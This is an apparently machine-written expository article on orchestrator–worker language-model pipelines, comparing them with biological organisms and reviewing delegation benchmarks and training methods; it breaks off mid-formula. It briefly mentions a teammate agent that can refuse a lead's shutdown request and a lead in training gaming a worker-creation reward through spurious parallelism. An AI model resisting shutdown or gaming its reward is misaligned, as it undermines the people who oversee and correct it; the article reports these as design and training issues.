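# Orchestrator–worker language-model pipelines: integrated wholes or managed aggregates

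## How an orchestrator–worker pipeline works

An orchestrator–worker pipeline runs several language-model instances on one task. One instance, the lead, splits the task into parts and writes a brief for each. Other instances, the workers, carry out the parts and send back reports, which the lead combines into one result. Developers also call the lead an orchestrator and the workers subagents. The pipeline consists of the lead and workers, the prompts that instruct them, the tools they can call, and the ordinary software that starts, stops and connects them. Typical uses are web research and work on large codebases.

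### Agents, tokens and context windows

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it cannot look anything up or change anything. It becomes an agent once the software around it lets it call tools, such as a web search, and adds the results to its input. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post about Claude's Research feature, defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop".

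Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalize the loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which initially contains only the task. The model reads the history and picks an action, αₜ = π(hₜ), where π is the model's way of choosing. The environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(αₜ). The software appends the action and the observation to the history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ). In their example, an agent searches for "pandas", gets back "Found 5 files", and reads that result as part of its history when it chooses its next tool call.

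Each step makes the history longer, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The lead in Anthropic's Research system had a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 English words by the usual rule of thumb. That is the length of a long book, but an agent that opens web pages adds each of them to its history, and a few dozen long documents can fill the window. The software therefore has to shorten the history, and the agent loses detail. In the formal description by Kim and colleagues, the software truncates the history. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, its programming tool, compacts the history as the window fills, replacing older text with a shorter version.

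One query in Anthropic's own tests asked for all the board members of the companies in the information technology sector of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single agent has to search one company after another, and the pages it read for the first still take up room in its context window when it reaches the fortieth. Anthropic reported that its single agent failed on this query and attributed the failure to slow, sequential searching. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a note on his weblog about the post, emphasized the context window more. He pointed out that if each part of the task has its own context, the system as a whole can process far more text than any one context could hold.

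Two instances can run the same model and differ only in the history each one reads. A Claude Code worker normally starts with a fresh context window. It works from a message the lead wrote for it, and it doesn't see the lead's conversation or the files the lead has already opened. The worker therefore can't access what the user said earlier unless the lead passed it on. The exception is the fork, a kind of worker that inherits the whole conversation up to that point.

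### One query through Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's post describes its system as of June 2025 in enough detail to follow a query from start to finish. At the time, the company was testing the system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, both now several generations old. Anthropic's example query is about AI agent companies in 2025.

The system first creates the lead, which Anthropic calls the LeadResearcher. The lead works out in writing which tools suit the query, how complex the query is, how many workers it needs and what each of them should do. It then saves this plan to a memory store outside its context window, so that the plan isn't lost if the lead's history passes 200,000 tokens and the system truncates it.

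Next the lead creates workers, and it does so by calling a tool, much as it would call a search engine. The lead's prompt, part of which Willison reproduces, instructs it to start several workers at the same time, typically three, unless the query is straightforward. It also instructs the lead to leave long runs of tool calls to the workers. Each worker receives a brief for its part of the query. (When early leads wrote vague briefs, workers repeated one another's searches.)

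A worker then runs the agent loop described above in its own context window. It searches, judges the results, looks for gaps and refines its next query, a cycle its prompt calls an "OODA" loop (observe, orient, decide, act). It may call three or more tools at once. Anthropic describes search as compression and the workers as filters. In the illustration, each worker goes through search results and sends the lead a list of companies, and the lead never reads most of the text behind that list.

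The 2025 system ran its workers synchronously, so the lead had to wait for every worker in a set to finish before continuing. The lead could not redirect a worker partway through a search, the workers could not coordinate with one another, and one slow search could block the whole system. Anthropic called this a bottleneck but accepted it because it kept coordination simple.

Once the workers have returned their reports, the lead combines them and evaluates whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it can create more workers or change its strategy, and the cycle repeats. The first workers' findings can therefore change the tasks the lead assigns to later ones.

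When the lead has enough material, the system leaves the research loop and passes everything to a separate CitationAgent. This agent goes through the documents and the research report to find where citations belong, and then the user gets an answer. According to Anthropic, the lead chooses its workers, but the surrounding software calls the CitationAgent at the end of the run, so even this pipeline has a stage that engineers fixed in advance.

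### Who can send messages to whom

In the Research system, the lead agent sends or receives every message between agents during the research loop. Kim and colleagues call this arrangement centralized and compare it with three others. They describe a group of agents by its communication topology, which is the list of who can send messages to whom, and its orchestration policy, which is the set of rules for combining outputs, overriding an agent and stopping.

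| Arrangement | Who can send messages to whom | How the result comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to a final aggregator; no messages between agents | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them |
| Centralized | The lead to each worker, and each worker to the lead | The lead splits the task, follows progress over one or more rounds and combines the reports |
| Decentralized | Every agent to every other agent | The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus |
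| Hybrid | The lead and the workers to each other, plus limited messages between workers | The lead directs, and workers also exchange findings |

The independent and centralized arrangements look the same in a diagram but differ in the work done at the hub. With four agents, each has four links, while a decentralized group has six. The aggregator in the independent arrangement only joins the agents' outputs together, without comparing them or taking a majority vote. Kim and colleagues set it up this way so that any gain would come from parallel work alone. The lead in the centralized arrangement divides the task and can go back to its workers for another round. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of what agents do. Coordination is the more interesting property for deciding whether a group forms one unit,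 and a diagram of the message channels doesn't show it.

They also define a single-agent system as one with a single loop controlled by one model instance, even if it uses tools or reviews its own output. This definition is awkward to apply to an orchestrator–worker pipeline, because the lead reaches its workers through a tool call.

Products don't always fit one row of the table. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, which documents an experimental feature that is off by default, describes a working hybrid. A lead creates tasks and "teammates", and the teammates message each other directly. A teammate that finishes a task can take the next free one from a shared list without waiting for the lead to assign it. The user can also talk to any teammate directly, and a teammate can refuse the lead's request to shut down and explain why. Even ordinary Claude Code workers can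 message each other if the lead named them when it created them, which makes a nominally centralized arrangement somewhat more hybrid.

### Fixed workflows and leads that decide at run time

Plenty of software chains several model calls together without a lead agent. For example, a program might always fetch the passages most similar to a question and then have a model answer from them. This is a fixed workflow, in which every query follows the same steps. Anthropic contrasts its Research system with this kind of static retrieval, arguing that nobody can specify the steps of research in advance because what an agent finds at one step determines what it should look for next.

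A run-time lead, rather than the programmer, decides how many workers to create, what each one does, and whether a second round is necessary. Two runs of the same query can therefore differ in structure. People still set limits on the lead's choices. Anthropic wrote rules of thumb into the lead's prompt, ranging from one agent for simple fact-finding to more than ten for complex research. The software enforces other limits, which the lead cannot override. According to *Multiagent orchestration*, Anthropic's current developer documentation for its Managed Agents service, a lead can have at most 25 worker threads at a time, and its workers cannot create workers of their own. Claude Code by default does not start another worker when 20 are already running, and it allows three layers of workers below the main conversation.

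Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (June 2026) describes a third case between these two, "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a program for the task and that program runs the workers. As with a run-time lead, the model makes the plan after it has seen the task. Once the program starts, however, the plan is in the code. Results pass from one worker to the next without going through the lead's context, and the lead can't send follow-up messages to workers in the run. Anthropic contrasts this with ordinary workers, where Claude decides turn by turn what to create next and every result enters a context window.

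The workers in both systems follow a plan from a single source, but "central direction" means something different in each. In the Research system, one instance directs throughout, reading each set of reports before anything else happens and adjusting as it goes. In a dynamic workflow, one instance can write the program and then talk to the user about something else while dozens of workers carry it out, and nothing at the centre keeps reading and adjusting.

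### Pipelines in use in late 2026

When Anthropic published its post in June 2025, Willison wrote that it had ended his long scepticism about systems of this kind. Nine months later, Willison (2026) described the pattern as "widely supported in coding agents now" and linked to several platforms' documentation. The developers' current manuals confirm that the feature is widely available, but they don't show how often people use it.

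Claude Code has built-in workers, including a read-only one for exploring code, and the lead delegates to a worker when a task matches its description. Workers now run in the background by default. The lead can also send a correction to a running worker, which the 2025 Research system could not do. In the Managed Agents service, where multi-agent orchestration is still in beta, a developer can list the workers in advance or let the lead define them as it goes. One of Anthropic's sample configurations has an "engineering lead" on Claude Opus 5.5, with a code reviewer and a test writer on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. All three share a file system and a set of credentials, but each keeps its own conversation history. In Managed Agents, a worker's thread stays open after it reports until someone archives it, so the lead can ask follow-up questions and the worker still has everything from its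 earlier turns.

OpenAI's programming tool Codex works in much the same way. According to its manual, *Subagents*, Codex creates specialized agents in parallel and collects their results in one response. Current releases enable this by default. How far the lead agent acts on its own depends on a setting. OpenAI explains that in ChatGPT Work, the highest level, Ultra, lets ChatGPT delegate suitable work to subagents unprompted. At the other levels, users who want parallel delegation should ask for it explicitly.

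In the ordinary centralized case, the user deals only with the lead, which takes a request and returns one answer covering all the work done in between. That work may be split among a dozen instances running on two or three different models. None of them has read what the others read, and many do nothing further once they have reported. This raises the question of whether direction by one lead makes the group a single unit, or whether it remains a set of separate agents that stay organized only as long as the lead, or the lead's program, keeps managing them. Biologists face a similar question about insect colonies and bodies made of cells, and David Queller and Joan Strassmann have proposed a test for it based on cooperation and conflict among the parts.

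## What makes a group an organism, and whether it needs a director

The evolutionary biologists Queller and Strassmann observe that every organism began as a group. A mouse's distant ancestors were single cells living on their own, and its mitochondria, the structures that supply its cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. In *Beyond society* (2009), they proposed defining an organism as a group whose parts now cooperate almost unanimously and have almost no conflicts. They call the degree to which a group has reached this state its organismality.

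The proposal rests on an older idea that natural selection can make something look designed for a purpose, as an eye looks designed for seeing, without a designer. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, called the organism the consolidated unit of design, and warned that "purpose" is a metaphor here, much as natural selection has no selector. The important question about a group is therefore whether its parts have evolved to serve the group or partly to work against one another.

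### Cooperation and conflict on separate axes

Cooperation and conflict need separate axes because a group can have little of either. In *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a Rice University press release about the proposal, Strassmann said that the opposite of high cooperation is its absence, rather than conflict. Neighbours who ignore each other, for example, neither cooperate nor fight. The two axes give four combinations of high and low cooperation and conflict.

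In the slides *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann place dozens of cases on this chart. A honeybee colony sits in the organism corner, with high cooperation and low conflict. A human city also requires a great deal of cooperation, but they judged it "far too full of conflicts" and put it among the societies. They call a clone of ordinary aphids a simple group, because the insects are genetically identical and have almost nothing to fight about, but do little for one another. Lions and gazelles are competitors, with plenty of conflict and almost no cooperation.

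A group can therefore fall short of being an organism because its members cooperate too little or, independently, because they conflict too much, and it can become one by overcoming either problem. On Queller and Strassmann's account, honeybee colonies evolved from societies that already cooperated but had to lose their conflicts. *Volvox*, a green alga that lives as hollow balls of cells, evolved from simple groups that had little conflict but had to gain cooperation.

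Queller and Strassmann score a group on what its parts do. They use genetic similarity, mutual dependence and joint reproduction to explain that behaviour, not to measure it, though all three make cooperation more likely. Honeybees show why this distinction matters. A queen mates with several males, so her daughters include full sisters and half-sisters. A worker would pass on more of her own genes if she favoured full sisters when raising new queens. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, says this potential conflict never becomes actual because workers can't reliably tell full sisters from half-sisters.

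In other cases the conflict is real and the insects suppress it. Worker bees can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males, and the queen and workers are each more closely related to their own sons than to each other's. Workers stop one another from reproducing, a behavior biologists call worker policing. A colony with effective policing scores low on conflict even though its members' genetic interests still differ.

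The parts of an organism have to work together, not just affect each other. *Problems of multi-species organisms* (Queller and Strassmann, 2016) uses the malaria parasite to argue against definitions that rely on interaction or integration alone. The parasite is tied to its human host's physiology in many ways, but each has adaptations that thwart the other.

In their 2009 survey, Queller and Strassmann found that many of the traits biologists commonly use to recognize organisms are not essential. These include physical contiguity, indivisibility, clonality or high relatedness, development from a single cell, the joint transmission of genes over the short or long term, the separation of reproductive cells from the rest of the body, and membership in the same species. A honeybee colony lacks several of these traits. Its foragers may be miles apart, a beekeeper can split it in two, and its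 workers have different fathers. In some deep-sea anglerfish, a male fuses permanently with an unrelated female, and Queller and Strassmann count the pair as one organism. They also allow that an organism could in principle consist of parts that interact only for a while, and leave it to observation whether such organisms exist.

### The 2010 refinement, and like and unlike parts

Taken literally, the 2009 definition includes too much. The parts of a cell in a living mouse's liver cooperate closely and hardly conflict, yet nobody calls that cell an organism. Strassmann and Queller excluded it in *The social organism* (2010) by adding that an organism has no affiliations above its own level as unified as those at that level. The liver cell belongs to a mouse that is just as unified, so the mouse is the organism. Oddly, the clause also implies that if a bee colony is as unified as the bees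 in it, the colony is the organism and a single bee is only a part of one.

They also conceded that some conflict may remain inside an organism. Biologists already had a metaphor for this, Egbert Leigh's "parliament of genes", in which most genes in a body share an interest in stopping any gene that spreads at the others' expense. Strassmann and Queller added parties, which have different interests, and committees, which work on particular tasks, but no prime minister. In their slides, an organism settles its conflicts either by giving the majority party power or by sharing power among committees.

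Organisms come in two kinds, which Queller named after the French revolutionary slogan. Fraternal organisms consist of like units, usually relatives, such as the cells of a body or the bees of a colony. The units are interchangeable at first, and the early advantage of grouping comes from numbers. Egalitarian organisms consist of unlike units that bring different abilities from the start, as a cell and its mitochondria do. "Egalitarian" here means that each partner has to keep reproducing in some way, not that the partners are equal. Each has to reproduce because helping an unrelated partner doesn't spread the helper's genes through relatives.

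Among relatives, one party can give up reproducing altogether. Under Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, selection favours helping if b × r₁ > c × r₂, where b is the number of extra siblings the helper raises, c is the number of its own offspring it forgoes, and r₁ and r₂ are its relatedness to siblings and to offspring. In a family with one mother and one father, r₁ and r₂ are both 0.5, so selection favours helping if b is larger than c. Among the cells of a clone, both are 1, so the condition is the same. But Bourke points out that the family still has potential conflicts over other matters, such as who replaces the founding queen, while the clone has none.

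Unrelated partners need some other reason to cooperate, such as reproducing together or staying together for life. Queller and Strassmann describe a pair with neither. *Cymothoa exigua* is a small crustacean that settles in a fish's mouth, damages the tongue until it shrivels to a stump, and attaches itself in the tongue's place. Some biologists have suggested that it then serves as a replacement tongue. But the two animals reproduce separately, and a fish may lose the crustacean as it grows. Studies of farmed fish have found tissue damage, anaemia and stunted growth. Queller and Strassmann conclude that the two are host and parasite, despite their close physical fit.

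### A rival test: can the parts live apart?

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) also requires very little conflict but adds mutual dependence. Units that could once reproduce on their own must now be able to reproduce only as part of the larger unit.

Honeybees pass both tests, but some of the more surprising organisms on Queller and Strassmann's list do not. Social aphids live in clones with specialized defenders. Queller and Strassmann accept such a clone as an organism with disconnected parts, but West and colleagues reject it because the breeding aphids can still breed without the defenders. West and colleagues also reject the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, which Queller and Strassmann call an "organism by aggregation". Its amoebae live separately until food runs out and then gather into a slug and a stalk. They can go many generations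 without gathering, and there is enough conflict among them to favour cheats.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a definition. West and colleagues want to explain how evolution produces new individuals that can't easily separate again, so they include dependence in their test. Queller and Strassmann treat dependence as one possible cause of cooperation and leave it out of their definition because they want to study whether it is. Their definition is more useful for assessing how well a group works together at a given moment, but it also gives a higher score to groups that may not last.

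Even for honeybees, it is an open question how long a group must hold together to count as an organism. Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016) argue in *Contextual organismality* that organismality can change with circumstances. They give the example of a colony reproducing. The potential queens fight to the death and show no cooperation, but once one queen is left, the colony has very high cooperation and low conflict. On their view, a single point on the chart cannot accurately describe a colony whose levels of cooperation and conflict change.

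Neither test gives a numerical limit on how much conflict a group can have. Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, discusses a related dispute over when a trait counts as an adaptation of the group. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen require that selection within the group stop, because the members are clones or because policing prevents competition, although Gardner later accepted "negligible" selection. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson require only that selection between groups make up more than half of the total. If 60 per cent of the selection on a trait acted between groups and 40 per cent within them, the trait would be a group adaptation for Sober and Wilson but not for Gardner and Grafen. Queller and Strassmann's "very little conflict" is much closer to Gardner and Grafen's standard, so a group with substantial infighting would not count as an organism even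 if cooperation mostly prevailed.

### Who organizes the work

Neither definition requires that one part direct the others, and real organisms differ a great deal in whether one does. In *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?*, Seeley (2002) explains that central control of a large system requires a decision-maker that can receive information scattered among the parts, integrate it, choose a course of action, and send instructions back. An adult animal with a brain and nerves can do this. Swimming siphonophores, relatives of the Portuguese man-of-war, can do it in a rudimentary way. Each is a colony of attached animals in which a shared network of nerves and a simple brain control the members that propel the colony.

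A honeybee colony has nothing of the kind. Seeley describes the queen as an oversized individual that lays eggs and gives no orders. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts search for one. A scout who finds a promising tree cavity spends 20 to 40 minutes inspecting features such as its volume, entrance size and height above the ground. She returns to the swarm and advertises the site with a waggle dance adjusted to the site's quality. She dances less over successive trips. The scouts reach a consensus through these dances, then make a piping signal that stimulates the other bees to warm up for flight. Finally, they run buzzing through the cluster, and it breaks up. No bee collects the scouts' findings and decides for the swarm.

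Dispersed control can also set the make-up of a colony. In some *Pheidole* ants, soldiers give off a chemical that inhibits larvae from becoming soldiers, so fewer larvae become soldiers when the colony has too many and more do when it has too few. The proportion of soldiers returns to a good level over a few generations of workers without any ant keeping count.

Seeley acknowledges that groups without a supervisor can coordinate badly. When an ant colony moves house, some workers carry the brood out of the old nest while others carry it back in. He also cites a report of army ants in Guyana that followed one another round a circle about 100 metres across for two days, gradually dying of exhaustion. He adds that needless duplication tends to arise without a supervisor, as it did at IBM in the 1980s, when divisions duplicated one another's activities after the company decentralized. None of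 the ants had anything to gain at the others' expense. Poor coordination is different from conflict, and a group can have a lot of one and almost none of the other.

A director is more likely to be found among paper wasps, whose colonies are small enough for one insect to influence all the others. In *Queen Regulation of Worker Foraging in Paper Wasps*, Reeve and Gamboa (1987) watched 29 colonies of *Polistes fuscatus* for 148 hours and found that the queen's activity, not just her presence, drove foraging. When they removed a queen, workers left the nest significantly less often. When they cooled a queen until she was inactive and put her back in the nest, departures fell even further. Departures rose when an inactive queen became active again.

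Other wasps in the same genus don't behave this way. *The queen is not a pacemaker in the small-colony wasps* (Jha, Casey-Ford and colleagues, including Queller and Strassmann, 2006) examined *P. instabilis* and *P. dominulus*. Activity on these nests comes in bursts, usually set off by a worker arriving at the nest or walking across it. Queens started no more bursts than the average worker did. In *P. dominulus*, colonies whose queen had been removed were about as active as colonies that still had one.

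This undermines the general rule that queens direct the work in small, simple colonies and that workers organize themselves only in large ones. It doesn't refute the earlier result, since the species and the measures both differ. Jha and colleagues concluded that queens in their two species control reproduction but not work. Using the word "control" for both makes it easy to miss that they are separate powers. A honeybee queen also gives off chemicals that inhibit workers from reproducing, but she doesn't tell them where to forage.

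The naked mole-rat queen comes closest to a boss. According to Queen Mary University of London's *A Reproductive Dictatorship*, colonies commonly contain around 100 animals. One queen and one or two males do all the breeding, and 98 per cent of mole-rats stay infertile for life. Hudson Reeve reported in *Nature* in 1992 that the queen also activates lazy workers. According to a Reed College course page that draws on his paper, she shoves animals that spend too much time grooming or sleeping. In the page's interpretation, this forces them to act in her interest instead of their own.

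### Control against conflict

The table below sorts these cases by who controls the group's activity and how much actual conflict there is among the parts. Placing each case requires a judgement. The table leaves out cooperation, which an organism also needs.

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Central control** | Adult mouse | Naked mole-rat colony; human army |
| **Dispersed control** | Redwood tree; honeybee colony with an established queen | *Melipona* bee colony; honeybee colony while rival queens fight |

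The lower left cell has entries, so an organism doesn't need a director. The honeybee colony is the best-known example, but the redwood is a safer one, because everybody agrees that a tree is an organism and it has neither a brain nor a queen. Seeley points out that animals early in development have not yet built the nervous system that will later direct them, so a mouse embryo also organizes itself without a director. It would be strange to say that it becomes an organism only when its brain starts working.

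Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, would object to the honeybee entry. They argue that biologists have been too quick to treat bee colonies as self-organized, and that a higher level of regulation acts on the local interactions. They also think this hierarchical regulation is what would make a colony an individual in its own right. If they are right, "dispersed" is a poor description of the colony. But they attribute the regulation to the organization of the colony as a whole, acting through exchanges between queen and workers and among the workers. They contrast this with simple colonies in which the queen does almost all the controlling. Their argument therefore supports the claim that an organism needs regulation, but not that one of its parts must be the regulator.

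The upper right cell bears on whether a director is enough, but its entries are less secure. Bourke counts a conflict as actual once it has a physical expression, such as fighting between group-mates, and the mole-rat queen's repeated shoving of her workers seems to qualify. But worker bees police each other, and their colony still counts as an organism. Perhaps the queen's shoving is so effective that little conflict is left, in which case her colony belongs on the left. Human groups are firmer evidence that a director is not enough. Seeley names military units among the groups with a high level of central, hierarchical control, and West and colleagues list humans as failing on both conflict and dependence. An army can be very well directed even when some of its soldiers do not want to be there.

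The lower right cell shows that dispersed control doesn't guarantee harmony either. West and colleagues judge that *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, are mutually dependent but have too much conflict. Seeley holds that no social insect has the communication network a central manager would need, so these bees and honeybees both lack a manager but differ in how much they conflict. A honeybee colony between queens allows the same comparison within one species, because its conflict rises and falls but no one directs the work in either case.

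A group therefore doesn't need central direction to be an organism, and direction alone is probably not enough. A director can add the cooperation that a simple group lacks, as the *fuscatus* queen does when her activity sends more foragers out. It can also prevent ants from carrying brood in both directions. In a society, the obstacle is conflict, because members want different things and telling them what to do doesn't change what they stand to gain. A director might suppress this conflict by force, and since Queller and Strassmann score actual conflict, suppressing all of it would satisfy that half of their definition. But worker policing achieves the same thing without a director, and a clone has no conflict to suppress.

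How badly a group does without its director does not show whether it was a unit. When the queen is gone, work slackens in *P. fuscatus* colonies but continues in *P. dominulus* colonies. A mouse without a brain does far worse than either, and nobody concludes that the mouse was only a managed collection of cells. Seeley treats this kind of collapse as a disadvantage of central control wherever it occurs. Whether the parts can survive on their own is more telling. Wasps that have lost their queen can each feed themselves, and some can go on to reproduce, whereas the mouse's cells die.

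## Splitting the task and briefing the workers

To split a task, which researchers call decomposition, a lead has to decide how many workers to create, which part each one gets, what order the parts run in and how much effort to spend on each. The lead then has to write these decisions down, because a worker with a fresh context window has only the information in its brief. A sensible division of the work can still fail if the lead describes it badly.

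### Number, parts, order and effort

Early versions of Anthropic's Research system sometimes created 50 workers for a simple query. Agents also kept searching when they already had enough results, or looked endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic concluded that agents are poor judges of how much effort a task needs, so it wrote the rules of thumb mentioned earlier into the lead's prompt. These rules also suggest 3 to 10 tool calls for the single agent that handles simple fact-finding, and 10 to 15 for each of the two to four workers that a direct comparison might need.

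Under these rules a comparison takes 20 to 60 calls, so a lead that treats a simple question as a comparison makes at least twice as many calls as it should. Fifty workers making ten calls each would make 500. The rules help only if the lead classifies the query correctly, and they don't specify where to divide the work. Some tasks have no good place to divide, and Kim and colleagues saw leads split them anyway in PlanCraft, a benchmark based on Minecraft.

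Order matters when one part needs the result of another. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose lead writes the order down. Each sub-task has a number and a list of the sub-tasks whose results it needs. If sub-tasks 1 and 2 look up the revenue of two companies and sub-task 3 compares them, the first two have empty lists and the third lists both. The software starts each sub-task once those on its list are finished, so 1 and 2 run at the same time and 3 waits. The lead plans only as far as the next milestone and reads the results before it sets another. A plan for the whole job would commit it to sub-tasks that the first results might make pointless.

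Effort includes the choice of model as well as the number of tool calls. The lead in E3-Orch is told to give each sub-task to the cheapest model capable of it. Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang (2026), in *PROGROUTER*, instead leave this choice to a separate program, which picks a model at each step based on the progress it predicts and the remaining budget.

### What a brief has to contain

According to Anthropic, every worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. The guidance on tools can determine whether a worker succeeds. For example, a worker searching the web won't find an answer that exists only in a company's Slack messages.

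Anthropic at first let the lead write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a worker explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Both interpretations of the brief were reasonable, and the workers couldn't consult one another about which was intended.

Suppose the user wanted to know why the shortage happened, whether it is over and what governments have done about it. The vague brief gives all three workers the same four-word phrase to interpret. A lead that followed Anthropic's four headings might write these briefs instead:

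| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Explain what caused the chip shortage that began in 2020 and why it hurt carmakers | Find out which chips are still scarce and how long buyers wait for them | List what the US and the EU have done to increase chip production |
| Boundaries | Stop at the end of 2022. Leave out government measures | Start in January 2023. Leave out government measures | Cover laws and subsidies since 2021. Don't assess current supply |
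| Tools and sources | Web search: carmakers' annual reports and trade press from the period | Web search: chipmakers' latest results and distributors' delivery times | Web search: official texts and budget documents |
| Output format | Up to five causes, each with a date and a source | A table of chip types, waiting times and sources | A table of measures, dates and sums |

The objectives remove the duplication that Anthropic saw, because only worker 2 now covers current supply. They still leave some overlap, which the other instructions prevent. The dates stop worker 1 from continuing to the present and worker 2 from starting with a history of the crisis. Both workers could also easily stray into government subsidies, which are worker 3's subject, so their instructions exclude government measures. Worker 3's last boundary stops it from checking whether the subsidies ended the shortage, which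 would repeat worker 2's research.

The other two lines do less to prevent duplication. Naming different sources makes all three workers less likely to open the same general article about the shortage. The output format keeps background material out of the reports, so the lead doesn't receive three introductions to the same crisis, but it doesn't prevent duplicate searching.

Boundaries can also create gaps. The obvious repair for Anthropic's case, giving one worker 2021 and another 2025, would leave the years between uncovered. No worker would detect the gap, because each would have completed its brief. The lead therefore has to check that the parts cover the whole task and don't overlap. Even with good boundaries, workers may still make incompatible choices where their parts meet, and this risk is greater when they are building something together than when they are looking things up.

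### How well models delegate

Anthropic's examples show what bad delegation looks like, but not how much delegation varies between models. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as leads, all choosing their workers from the same pool of six smaller models. For each worker, the lead specified a role, a model, a set of tools and a brief. The benchmark prevented the lead from using tools or answering by itself, and hid part of the task from it, so that it couldn't make up for poor delegation by doing the work alone.

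The benchmark has 400 items, 50 for each of eight tasks. Three tasks mainly test splitting: downloading a specified set of files, answering questions about more than 24 documents, and solving difficult mathematics problems. Three test delegation: reviewing a scientific paper from several perspectives, diagnosing software failures, and a treasure hunt. The last two test combining the workers' material into a long survey article or a table of facts from the web.

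In the treasure hunt, the lead is a commander who can't leave the base. It creates fast scouts to explore a hidden map, collect keys and open chests, and slower carriers to bring the chests home. Only delivered chests count. The best lead scored 10.33 out of 100 and two scored zero, so knowing the types of worker was evidently not enough to direct them well.

Averaged over the eight tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 50.49 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 43.51, though newer models have since replaced both. Seven other leads scored between 32.81 and 40.62, and the small model Qwen3-30b-a3b scored 25.15. These averages combine different measures, so a single task is easier to interpret. The file-download task measures whether the right files ended up in the right places with few extras. GPT-5.4 scored 87.84 on it, and Qwen3-30b-a3b scored 21.70. When Gao and colleagues ran selected settings five times, the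 standard deviations were only about 0.7 to 1.6 points. All the leads had the same workers available, so the differences come from what the leads did, including which workers they chose and how they combined the results.

Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade the leads' decisions from 0 to 100, separately for splitting, delegating and combining. The grader ignored whether the final answer was right. They told it to penalize vague plans such as "analyze everything", the same subproblem under different labels, and workers with overlapping responsibilities. A lead that sent three workers the semiconductor brief would lose marks for both splitting and delegating. Faults in combining include ignoring a report and trusting one worker despite conflicting evidence from another.

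Combining scored lowest overall, and weaker models did especially badly at it. The grader's scores correlated with a human annotator's at 0.68 to 0.79, depending on the skill and the type of correlation. That agreement is close enough to support a broad ranking of the three skills, but too loose to draw strong conclusions from small differences between models.

Running more workers at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 kept the most workers running, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the leads avoided unnecessary waiting and repeated work.

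More spending explains only part of the benefit of delegation. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the lead, the group scored 40.50 on the long article. A single Haiku agent scored 26.19, which rose to 31.25 when it could keep revising until it had spent as much as the group. The group also beat this equally expensive single agent on the document questions and the web table, but not on failure diagnosis. However, the group could use six different models and the single agent only one, so some of the group's advantage may have come from mixing models.

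### Training a lead instead of prompting it

A developer can also train a lead to delegate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes the decisions behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI used this method for the "Agent Swarm" described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the swarm can have up to 100 workers and make up to 1,500 tool calls.

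The team trained only the lead, treating the workers' reports like any other information from outside. The workers were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Training everything together would have made it hard to assign credit, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each worker did.

The team found that a lead in training tends to fall back on doing everything itself, which it calls serial collapse. It therefore added a reward for creating workers. But a lead can collect that reward by creating many workers without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which the team calls spurious parallelism. A second extra reward, for sub-tasks that workers finish, addresses this. The full reward is

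r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf,

where r_parallel rewards creating workers, r_finish is the share of sub-tasks finished and r_perf scores the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the result counts.

The team also limited the lead's time, measured in what it calls critical steps. For each stage of the work, it counts the lead's own steps plus those of the slowest worker:

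critical steps = Σₜ (mₜ + maxᵢ sₜ,ᵢ),

where mₜ is the number of steps the lead takes in stage t and sₜ,ᵢ is the number that worker i takes. If the lead spends one step starting three workers, and they take 10, 12 and 20 steps, the stage costs 21 critical steps even though the agents take 43 altogether. Splitting the longest job evenly between two workers reduces the cost to 13.

This measure encourages balanced division, but it doesn't penalize duplication. A fourth worker that repeated the 12-step job would leave the measure at 21 and, if it finished, wouldn't lower r_finish. The lead would have a reason to avoid the duplicate only if the duplicate made the final result worse.

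The swarm scored 78.4 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, where a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 60.6. It scored 79.0 against 72.7 on WideSearch, a test of compiling large tables of facts, and 58.3 against 41.6 on the team's own benchmark. It also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. Because every comparison is with one agent, the gains include whatever the extra workers and context windows would have added under an untrained lead.

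In E3-Orch, Liu and colleagues also keep the workers fixed and train only the lead, but they reward its individual decisions. They take a partly finished run, branch it where the lead chooses its next milestone or replans, and continue each branch to the end. The branches share everything up to that decision, so comparing them shows more about the decision than comparing unrelated runs would.

Each decision earns three rewards. The first is for success and takes into account how many continuations the researchers have seen. If k out of n continuations succeed, the reward is the probability that ψ₁ > ψ₀, where

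ψ₁ ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) and ψ₀ ~ Beta(1, n + 1).

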